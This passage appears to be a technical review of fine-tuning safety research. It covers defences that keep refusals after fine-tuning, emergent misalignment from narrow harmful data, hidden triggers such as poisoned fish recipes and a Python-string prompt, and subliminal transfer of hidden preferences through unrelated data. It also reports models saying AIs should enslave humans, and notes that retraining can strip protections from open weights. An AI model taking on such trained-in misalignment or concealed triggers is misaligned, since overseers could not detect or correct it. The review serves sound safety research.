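| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Merging kept all of the improvement on the new tasks and removed much of the damage, especially for medical advice. Values of λ around 0.5 to 0.6 worked best. The safety basin that Peng and colleagues found could explain this. If a model keeps refusing harmful requests up to a certain distance from its starting weights and then abruptly stops, undoing half of the update can bring it back inside the basin. The new skill apparently needs only part of the update.

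In one case, the merged model was safer than both the original and the fine-tuned model, which closeness to the original can't explain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 5.9% of the instructions before fine-tuning, 9.8% after it and 1.9% after merging. More elaborate merging formulas had mixed results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical advice. Two, SLERP and DARE, left the unsafe rate at 23% to 24%. A third, Model Stock, which merges three tuned models with the original, lowered it to 2.1% but lost part of the improvement on the task.

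These are the most encouraging results for weight distance on harmless data, because the method needs only the two sets of weights and a few trials of λ. All the training data was harmless, and Farn and colleagues say the method's performance on data contaminated with harmful examples has yet to be studied.

### Restricting the direction of movement

AsFT, short for "anchoring safety in fine-tuning", uses the pretrained base model as well, but only to define a direction. Yang and colleagues subtract the base weights from the safety-trained ones:

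d = θ_safe − θ_base

They then split each fine-tuning update ΔW into the part along d and the part perpendicular to it, and penalize only the second:

C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

C projects a weight change onto d, so I − C keeps only the part perpendicular to d. The idea is that the model tolerates movement along d well, since this continues or reverses the safety training, while harmful fine-tuning moves the weights perpendicular to d. In three models, the weights could move 13 to 67 times as far along d as along a harmful update before refusals failed.

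The evidence for penalizing everything perpendicular to d is much weaker. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to d, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, but so are random directions, at 0.0085. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Random noise left refusals intact over a considerable distance in Peng and colleagues' experiments, so most of what the penalty restrains is probably harmless.

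If d is a single vector over all the weights, the part of a harmful update perpendicular to d contains more than 99.999% of the update's squared length. The AsFT penalty is then almost exactly L2-SP with the safety-trained model as reference, and its good results would be evidence for L2-SP. Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing only movement along d, and harmful answers stayed common at every penalty strength. They take this as evidence that the direction matters, but penalizing movement that hardly occurs would have no effect whether or not the direction matters. A plain L2 penalty on the whole update would have been a more informative comparison.

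The formula has a different problem if d is a separate matrix for each layer. When d is square and has full rank,

d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ = d d⁻¹(dᵀ)⁻¹dᵀ = I

and the penalty is zero for every update. Full rank is likely here, since Wang found that instruction-tuning updates in Qwen are hard to compress into low-rank factors. The reported results must then depend on some approximation that the formula leaves out.

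*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this projection after training and has the same difficulty. For each layer, the method measures the distance between the LoRA update and its projection, then deletes the updates with the largest distances. This returns those layers to the safety-trained weights and leaves the others as they are. The paper fine-tunes the attention matrices, which are square in Llama-2-7B, so a full-rank difference would make every distance zero.

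Their method nevertheless worked well in their tests. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on ordinary Alpaca data, deleting ten updates lowered the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 25.2% to 4.6%, without reducing its score for how closely its answers matched the reference answers. In another test, the choice of distance measure made little difference, with rates of 6.9% and 7.0% for two versions. Deleting 20 updates instead of 10 in that test raised the rate to 8.6%, although it returned more of the model to its safety-trained weights. A comparison with ten layers chosen at random would show how much the projection contributes.

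A fixed projection can also go out of date, because the directions that affect safety may rotate as the weights move.

### Holding the refusal words in place

Safety token regularization works on outputs. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, took common words from refusals ("I", "cannot" and "can't") and penalized changes in their logits relative to the chat model. At each position in a training example, the penalty is

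λ Σ (logit in chat model − logit in new model)², summed over the chosen words

and the program averages it over positions. It needs no harmful prompts or stored safety examples, because it uses the same text as the fine-tuning itself. Unlike the token-wise objective of Qi and colleagues, which slows learning on whatever tokens open the training answers, it protects the same few words at every position.

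After LoRA training on Alpaca, the penalty on "I" lowered the harmful response rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.7% to 2.9% at rank 16, and from 31.7% to 0% at rank 32. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, it lowered the rate from 13.8% to 3.1% at rank 16, and from 14.5% to 1.5% at rank 32.

The penalty can miss a change in behavior, because a word's probability depends on how its logit compares with those of all the other words. Suppose a model chooses between "I", with a logit of 10, and "Sure", with a logit of 5. It starts with "I" 99.3% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" to 15 and leaves the logit of "I" at 10, the probability of "I" falls to 0.7%, but a penalty on the logit of "I" is still zero. The results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually cause this, but the method doesn't prevent it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead applies a KL penalty,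 which compares probabilities, to safety tokens.

The penalty's effect on usefulness is also unclear. In a separate test, Bach and Tran trained Llama models on common-sense questions. At rank 16, accuracy was 67.8% with the penalty and 66.8% with plain LoRA; at rank 64, it was 70.8% and 54.8%. Much of this advantage comes from plain LoRA becoming unstable at higher ranks. They also used a weak penalty of 0.1 for these questions and stronger ones for riskier data, so the test doesn't show how the stronger penalties affect usefulness.

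A developer who chooses the penalty's strength for each dataset has to judge how risky the data is before training on it. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, February 2026) proposes an adaptive penalty, so the developer doesn't have to commit to one fixed strength.

### Deliberately harmful training data

When the fine-tuning data is harmless, a method only has to stop the model from losing its refusals as a side effect. Harmful examples directly train the model to comply, so the training loss works against the penalty. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer after training on data that included harmful examples or examples that stress obedience. The studies used different test prompts and judges, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

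| Method | Model and ordinary data | Harmful data | Plain fine-tuning | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Llama-2-7B-Chat, none | 10 obedience examples | 45.8 | 0 |
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat, news | 10% of 1,000 examples | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat, news | 20% of 1,000 examples | 46.8 | 6.0 |
| AsFT | Llama-3-8B, news | 10% of 1,000 examples | 73.6 | 15.2 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 100 added to 1,000 | 80.8 | 7.2 |
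| Safety token regularization | Llama-2-7B-Chat, none | 100 examples | 62.3 | 0 |
| Safety token regularization | Llama-3-8B, none | 100 examples | 47.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning without forgetting | Llama-2-7B, math | 20% of the data | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Dark experience replay | Llama-2-7B, math | 20% of the data | 83.3 | 3.5 |

Several methods, including some that act on weights, kept most refusals. With AsFT, accuracy at sorting news articles stayed within about a point of plain fine-tuning when 10% or 20% of the data was harmful. AsFT showed little benefit on clean news articles, where plain fine-tuning raised the harmful rate only to 2.4%, compared with 1.6% for AsFT. Weight averaging reached 0% on the ten obedience examples, but gentler training settings did too, which makes the result weaker evidence for averaging. When all the data is harmful, a method can succeed by preventing the model from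 learning anything, so tests that mix in ordinary tasks are more informative.

Learning without forgetting failed when 20% of the examples were harmful. It penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training inputs, so when these include harmful requests, the penalty conflicts with the answers the model is learning to give. Alssum and colleagues report that the method still worked when 10% were harmful, with unsafe rates of 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% on the three tasks. These rates are identical to the ones for clean data, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so a copying error may have affected one set.

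Even with 30% harmful data, dark experience replay kept the unsafe rate to 4.8%. It also needed few safety examples. With 10% harmful data, cutting the stored prompts from 250 to 50 raised the unsafe rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But in the 10% test, the model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Excessive refusal can therefore account for part of a low unsafe rate.

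Alssum and colleagues assume that a company fine-tunes models for its customers. The customers supply the data, which may include harmful examples, but the company runs the training and can add any penalty it likes. Someone who has the weights of an open model controls the training themselves. They can leave out the penalty, skip the merging step, or take a model that another developer fine-tuned with these protections and retrain it without them.

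## Narrow harmful training data and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on answers to harmful requests teaches it to comply with such requests. Fine-tuning on a narrower kind of bad behavior can also change how the model answers harmless questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give illegal advice and say that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

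On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the original team had registered in advance.

Emergent misalignment is different from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned either, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content. They also found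 emergent misalignment in a base model, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

A model could fit the insecure-code data by writing bad code and changing nothing else. To study why fine-tuning doesn't find this narrow solution, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, trained a narrowly misaligned model by penalizing KL divergence from the original model, then compared it with a broadly misaligned one. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that the broad solution is more stable and requires a weight change with a smaller norm. When the narrow model was trained further without the penalty, it soon became broadly misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026)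 describes an argument that the broad solution also has a lower loss.

A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the weights g and m start at zero, and the log-odds of a bad answer rise by 3g + m on medical prompts and by 3g on all other prompts. Training on bad medical advice requires a rise of 6 on medical prompts.

| Solution | g | m | Weight distance | Rise on medical prompts | Rise on other prompts |
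|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Narrow | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both solutions fit the training data equally well, but an L2-SP penalty is ten times as large for the narrow one. Strengthening the penalty doesn't lead the model to the narrow solution, because it shrinks g and m in the same proportion, so the rise on other prompts stays at 90% of the rise on medical ones. A KL penalty on non-medical prompts restrains only g, which pushes the model toward the narrow solution. If the developer then removes the KL penalty and keeps training, the gradient for g is three times the gradient for m, and 90% of any further rise on medical prompts carries over to other prompts.

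If real models resemble this example, a preference for small weight changes favors the worse generalization. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some indirect support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fit the data at least as well as another but stayed much better aligned on other questions. They found none, and broad misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell.

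Different training sets may not lead to the same broad solution, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which different training sets shift a model's activations toward misalignment. In an Olmo model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause of the broad generalization as contested.

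### Stopping earlier

The claim that broad misalignment needs a smaller weight change applies to solutions that fit the training data about equally well. A developer can also accept a slightly worse fit and change the weights less. In the two-weight model, suppose the log-odds of a bad answer start at −4 on medical prompts and −7 on others. Full training raises the probability of a bad answer to 88% on medical prompts and 17% on others. Half the weight change gives 27% and 1.3%, so broad misalignment falls proportionally much more than narrow misalignment.

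Schreiber and Goldstein's results are consistent with this. They fine-tuned 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse on 240 unrelated prompts. Only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, met this criterion with both random seeds. In the seven runs that showed the effect, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before the difference became significant. They couldn't access checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

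Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the secure and insecure versions began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, while skill at the coding task kept improving. Schreiber and Goldstein's test can also miss slight misalignment, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Even so, Schreiber and Goldstein's results are evidence against reading Soligo's finding as a reason to prefer large weight changes, because a lower learning rate and fewer steps normally keep a model closer to its starting weights, and in their experiments both reduced the harm.

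### Penalties on outputs and activations

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defenses that a company could apply while fine-tuning a model on a customer's data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. A language-model judge scored the models' answers to 24 general questions and to 30 questions from the training domain.

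The KL penalty used the original safety-trained model as its reference, had a strength of 0.1, and was computed only on the training data. LDIFS, first designed to stop models from forgetting concepts, penalized the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' internal activations at every fifth layer. Persona steering added an "evil" vector to the activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to move in that direction. Inoculation prompting put an instruction to be evil in the system prompt during training. The remaining two methods mixed harmless examples into the training data, equal to 5% of its size.

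Each cell shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage in the training domain. A good defense lowers the first number without changing the second, so that the model can still learn its task.

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
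| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
| Random safety data | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| Selected safety data | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every domain, but it also suppressed much of the narrow behavior. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the figure for legal data is 3.0% rather than 2.2% in the paper's test of different penalty strengths, even though the setting is the same.

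That test also shows how closely broad and narrow misalignment are linked. On legal data, a strength of 0.03 left 18.4% of general answers misaligned, and a strength of 0.3 removed nearly all misalignment of both kinds. On code, a strength of 0.03 cut the broad rate from 4.0% to 0.5% but left the narrow rate at 50.2%.

LDIFS had almost no effect. Raising its strength a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, did not clearly change misalignment or learning in the training domain. The penalty was probably too small at every setting to influence training, so this result is weak evidence against penalizing activation distance.

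Kaczér and colleagues did not test a penalty on weight distance. Their runs used weight decay on LoRA's factors, but at the published settings it shrank the factors by less than 0.04% over a run. Their comparison therefore can't show whether L2-SP would do better or worse than KL. In the two-weight model, halving the weight change reduces broad misalignment much more than narrow misalignment, the same pattern the KL penalty produced. A weight penalty or earlier stopping might have achieved something similar.

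### How a penalty on training prompts affects other prompts

The KL penalty reduced misalignment on general questions even though it measured outputs only on the training data. To see why, take one layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, and suppose that training on an input k changes the matrix by

ΔW = u kᵀ

The layer's output for another input k′ then changes by

ΔW k′ = (k · k′) u

If k and k′ both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the second output moves 90% as far as the first. If they are perpendicular, it doesn't move at all. A KL penalty on the training prompt shrinks u, which also shrinks the change for every overlapping input. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why a KL penalty can protect facts that are not in the training data. The size of ΔW doesn't depend on whether k and k′ overlap, so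 a penalty on weight distance gives no extra protection to the knowledge most at risk.

The same formula shows that the protection is incomplete, because any part of u that remains despite the penalty still affects other prompts. If k′ points the same way as k but is twice as long, its output changes twice as much as the training output, and the penalty doesn't measure that change. In Kaczér and colleagues' results, the rate of general misalignment after legal and medical training with the KL penalty was still 20 to 28 times the original model's rate of 0.08%.

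Li and colleagues found that overlap of this kind predicts where misalignment appears. For 822 prompts, they measured the distance between each prompt's representation in the original model and the average representation of the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that training data written as code caused, on average, 52.5% less misalignment than the same content written as requests for advice.

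### What the KL penalty prevents a model from learning

A KL penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to the starting model's can also block useful changes. Kaczér and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with redefined symbols, such as + and × swapped. On three versions of the task, plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty reached 0% to 1%. When the symbols had their ordinary meanings, the model trained with the penalty scored 48%, compared with 37% for plain fine-tuning.

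The penalty's nominal strength doesn't fully explain this failure. If it is a forward KL averaged over tokens in the same way as the training loss, the best distribution at each token is

(training answer + 0.1 × original distribution) / 1.1

which gives the training answer at least 91% of the probability. An accuracy near zero suggests that the penalty slowed training too much or was effectively stronger than 0.1. A weaker one might have let the model learn the task.

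The model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. The results for Faroese and the new arithmetic may differ because of the probabilities the original model assigned to the answers each task requires. Faroese answers are copied from a given text, so the model could already assign them a reasonable probability, but it assigned a very low probability to the new arithmetic answers.

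*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff. In a Qwen model trained on malicious responses, a KL penalty of strength 5 cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6% but lowered task accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%, averaged over repeated runs.

### Mixing in selected safety data

The method that did best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' study has no penalty. They mixed ordinary requests and good answers into the harmful training data, choosing the answers that misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does. For each example they calculated

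score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of original model) / (loss of original model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. They trained the misaligned models on domains other than the one under test, since a company wouldn't know in advance what a customer's data contains. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent, so the team removed them.

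Adding 5% of such data cut broad misalignment by an average of 94.3% without removing the narrow behavior. The new arithmetic and Faroese tasks remained roughly as easy to learn as before. In the two-weight model, safety data on non-medical prompts works like a KL penalty on those prompts, because it counteracts any increase in g without constraining m.

The advantage was smaller in a larger model. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on medical data, 5% selected data lowered general misalignment from 35.4% to 7.9%, while the KL penalty lowered it to 2.5%. Increasing the safety data to 50% lowered it to 0.4%.

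Safety data can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the coding data, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

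They found the same problem when the harmful and harmless examples looked alike. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to a user bored on a road trip. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove this kind of trigger from models trained on insecure code. A low rate of misaligned answers to general questions is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

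Surface features of the data can also make a repair look more effective than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of the effect came from differences in answer length.

### Restraining chosen features

LDIFS penalizes changes in all of a model's activations, but the changes that cause misalignment may be a small part of the total. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalized changes in only 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into tens of thousands of separate features. Shifting any of the 20 in one direction made the original model more misaligned, and shifting it in the opposite direction made a misaligned model less so. The penalty applies only when fine-tuning moves a feature in the harmful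 direction.

After training on bad financial advice, 40% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with little effect on the task. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Also freezing the layers after the restrained one reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, and answers stayed coherent. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, this method gave a better tradeoff than a KL penalty.

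Misalignment returned when training continued for several more passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests suggest that the model had found other features, at or before the restrained layer, that produced the same behavior.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared restricting activations with restricting weight updates. Nadaf recorded how the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct differ when a prompt describes the speaker as reckless or as careful, and extracted the few directions that capture most of the difference. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of directions had no effect. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient instead, to keep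 the weight updates out of them, left misalignment at about 27%.

Restraining the activations also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, and all of Nadaf's results come from one model. It is therefore unclear whether the method can prevent broad misalignment while still letting a model learn the task, or whether it blocks both.

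## Hidden preferences passed on through unrelated training data

A model can pick up a preference from training data that shows no trace of it, as Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, in its system prompt to love cats, and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists. After training, the student named the cat as its favorite animal more often than before. They called this subliminal learning.

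In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that common ways of restraining the student often made the transfer stronger. This is surprising because restraint seems like it should protect against the transfer. Continuing a list of numbers requires no change in how a model answers questions about animals, and a penalty on unnecessary change should leave those answers alone.

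### One small step toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that when a student and teacher share a starting point, one small step toward the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version. Suppose further training moves the teacher from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the student's training inputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by

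δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

Δᵀδ = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. If the student minimizes KL divergence instead, the Fisher information matrix F on the training inputs takes the place of JᵀJ. The overlap is then ηΔᵀFΔ, or about 2η times the KL divergence between the teacher and the starting model on those inputs.

If the teacher took one small gradient step on its own loss, Δ points in the direction that reduces that loss fastest. To first order, the student's step then cannot raise that loss, even though the student never trains on it.

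The overlap can still be tiny. Suppose a model's output on number lists changes by a + 0.1b when two weights change by a and b, and the second weight also controls a preference for cats. If only the teacher's second weight changes, by 1, its output shifts by 0.1. Gradient descent on the squared difference between the two models' outputs then takes the student to a = 0.099 and b = 0.0099. The student matches the teacher's numbers exactly but has only about 1% of the teacher's preference for cats.

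The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can make the overlap negative. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the main experiments the teacher differs from the student only in its system prompt, so there is no Δ. The theorem applies directly only when the teacher acquired its preference by fine-tuning, a case that Cloud and colleagues also tested.

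A guarantee about one step also does not extend to a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this over many steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones, and the teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it reached 55% accuracy on digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradient for matching the teacher overlapped with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, though the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

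*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for this kind of network. Over many steps, part of the update continues to favor the teacher's task, but weight drift and the influence of other examples break the strict guarantee. Zhang and Chen found that students learned more as the teacher moved farther from its starting weights, up to a point, and then learned less.

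### Stronger restraints and stronger transfer

Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student and tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, and a rank-1 LoRA student did so 87% of the time. Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256 for all four animals they tested.

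They then tested whether penalties would have the same effect as a low rank. For LoRA students, they applied an L1 or L2 penalty to the factors B and A. For full fine-tuning, they penalized the distance from the original instruction-tuned weights, so the L2 version is L2-SP.

They also tested a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions with a system prompt to favor something such as Catholicism. Filters and a language-model judge remove every answer that seems to refer to the favored subject. The student was Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. The table shows how often single students named the cat or Catholicism.

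| Training data | Student | No penalty (%) | L1 (%) | L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 number lists | LoRA, rank 8 | 62 | not tested | not tested |
| 10,000 number lists | LoRA, rank 128 | 0 | 80 | 78 |
| 10,000 number lists | LoRA, rank 256 | very little | 71 | 79 |
| Ordinary instructions | LoRA, rank 8 | 54 | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 26 | 38 | 52 |
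| Ordinary instructions | Full fine-tuning | 14 | 19 | 21 |

With a suitable penalty, high-rank students mostly acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 student, or more strongly. These penalties were unusually strong, however. The L2 penalty multiplies each factor by 1 − ηλ at every step, and Feng and colleagues tested λ from 10 to 1,000 on the number lists. Ordinary weight decay uses λ of about 0.01 to 0.1, which would shrink the factors by less than 1% over a run of this length.

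Phantom transfer is also not entirely subliminal. About one answer in 200 in the Catholicism data contained a word like "grace" or "reverence". When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often.

### Preference data and DPO's beta

The third setting, logit-linear selection, needs no text from a biased teacher. It picks pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset. Take a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, and let s be a system prompt such as "You really love owls." The score of the pair is

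w = [ln p(y₊ | x, s) − ln p(y₋ | x, s)] − [ln p(y₊ | x) − ln p(y₋ | x)]

Suppose the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are −20 and −19 without the system prompt, and −18 and −19.5 with it. The score is 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5, so the owl prompt shifts the model strongly toward the preferred answer. Feng and colleagues also adjusted the score for length. Training the student with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs gives it a preference for owls. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), data selected this way also affects students built on other models, whereas number lists rarely do.

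Feng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model this way and counted how many of its stories contained owls. The reference model was the same instruction-tuned model before DPO, and β set how strongly training pulled the student toward it. At a β of 0.02, students barely acquired the preference. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the transfer for every student tested. At 0.64, students lost some or all of the gain, although they kept getting better at predicting which answer in a new pair people preferred.

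The effect therefore appears with penalties on outputs as well as on weights, but only over a limited range of strengths. This limit is expected, since a strong enough penalty of either kind would stop the student from learning anything. It is also unclear whether the students trained with a larger β ended closer to the reference model, because Feng and colleagues retuned the learning rate for each β, and the learning rate also affects how far DPO moves a model.

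### Why a restrained student might learn the preference

A student can fit the teacher's numbers by memorizing individual lists or by adopting the preference that shaped them all. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the preference is the simpler change and that restraints favor simpler changes. Suppose memorizing takes 0.001 units of change per list and adopting the preference takes 5 units in total. With 10,000 lists, memorizing takes 10 units. An unrestrained student may still memorize them because that fits the training lists more closely, but a penalty on change favors the preference. With 500,000 lists, memorizing takes 500 units, and even an unrestrained student should adopt the preference.

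The results match this prediction. With 10,000 lists, only the lowest-rank students acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students of every rank did, as did a fully fine-tuned student. Repeating the same lists was much less effective than adding new ones. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, high-rank students had seen 400,000 examples, but their preference was weaker than after two passes through 25,800 different lists.

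More data may also work because each list contains a faint trace of the teacher's preference and a lot of random variation, and averaging over more lists makes the trace clearer. This explanation wouldn't require the student to favor simple solutions. More data also doesn't keep the weights near their starting point, so these results provide little evidence about closeness itself.

The structure of the updates provides more direct evidence. Feng and colleagues calculated an effective rank, which counts the directions in an update and gives more weight to the larger ones. The unpenalized rank-128 student had an effective rank of 37 and no preference for cats. With the L2 penalty, the effective rank was 1.4. Keeping only the largest direction of this update in each weight matrix left the preference almost intact, at 72% compared with 78% for the full update.

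This collapse is expected, because weight decay on LoRA's factors removes an update's small components. L2-SP on the full weights does not tend to do this. In the phantom-transfer test, the effective rank of the fully fine-tuned student was about 1,000 with or without L2-SP, and the preference rose only from 14% to 21%. The amplification may come mostly from forcing the update into a few directions, rather than from keeping the weights close to where they started. The low-rank students also used larger learning rates, so their weights did not necessarily move less.

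Low rank isn't essential for passing on a preference, though. A student fully fine-tuned on a million lists from a teacher that preferred owls named the owl 86% of the time, with an effective rank of over 1,900.

### The dispute over LoRA and optimizers

Two papers from June 2026 describe subliminal learning as more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak at intermediate ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a much larger one. When they repeated the comparison and tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. They attribute the lack of transfer under full fine-tuning to too little data.

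Their answer depends on how they chose the learning rates. At each rank, they used the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherently. A developer who doesn't know about the hidden preference would more likely choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. Under that rule, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank. In phantom transfer, the two rules gave mostly the same results.

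Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends heavily on context. They trained a Qwen student, under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's default prompt, below the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues trained and tested their students under the same default prompt, so the stronger preferences they measured might not appear under another.

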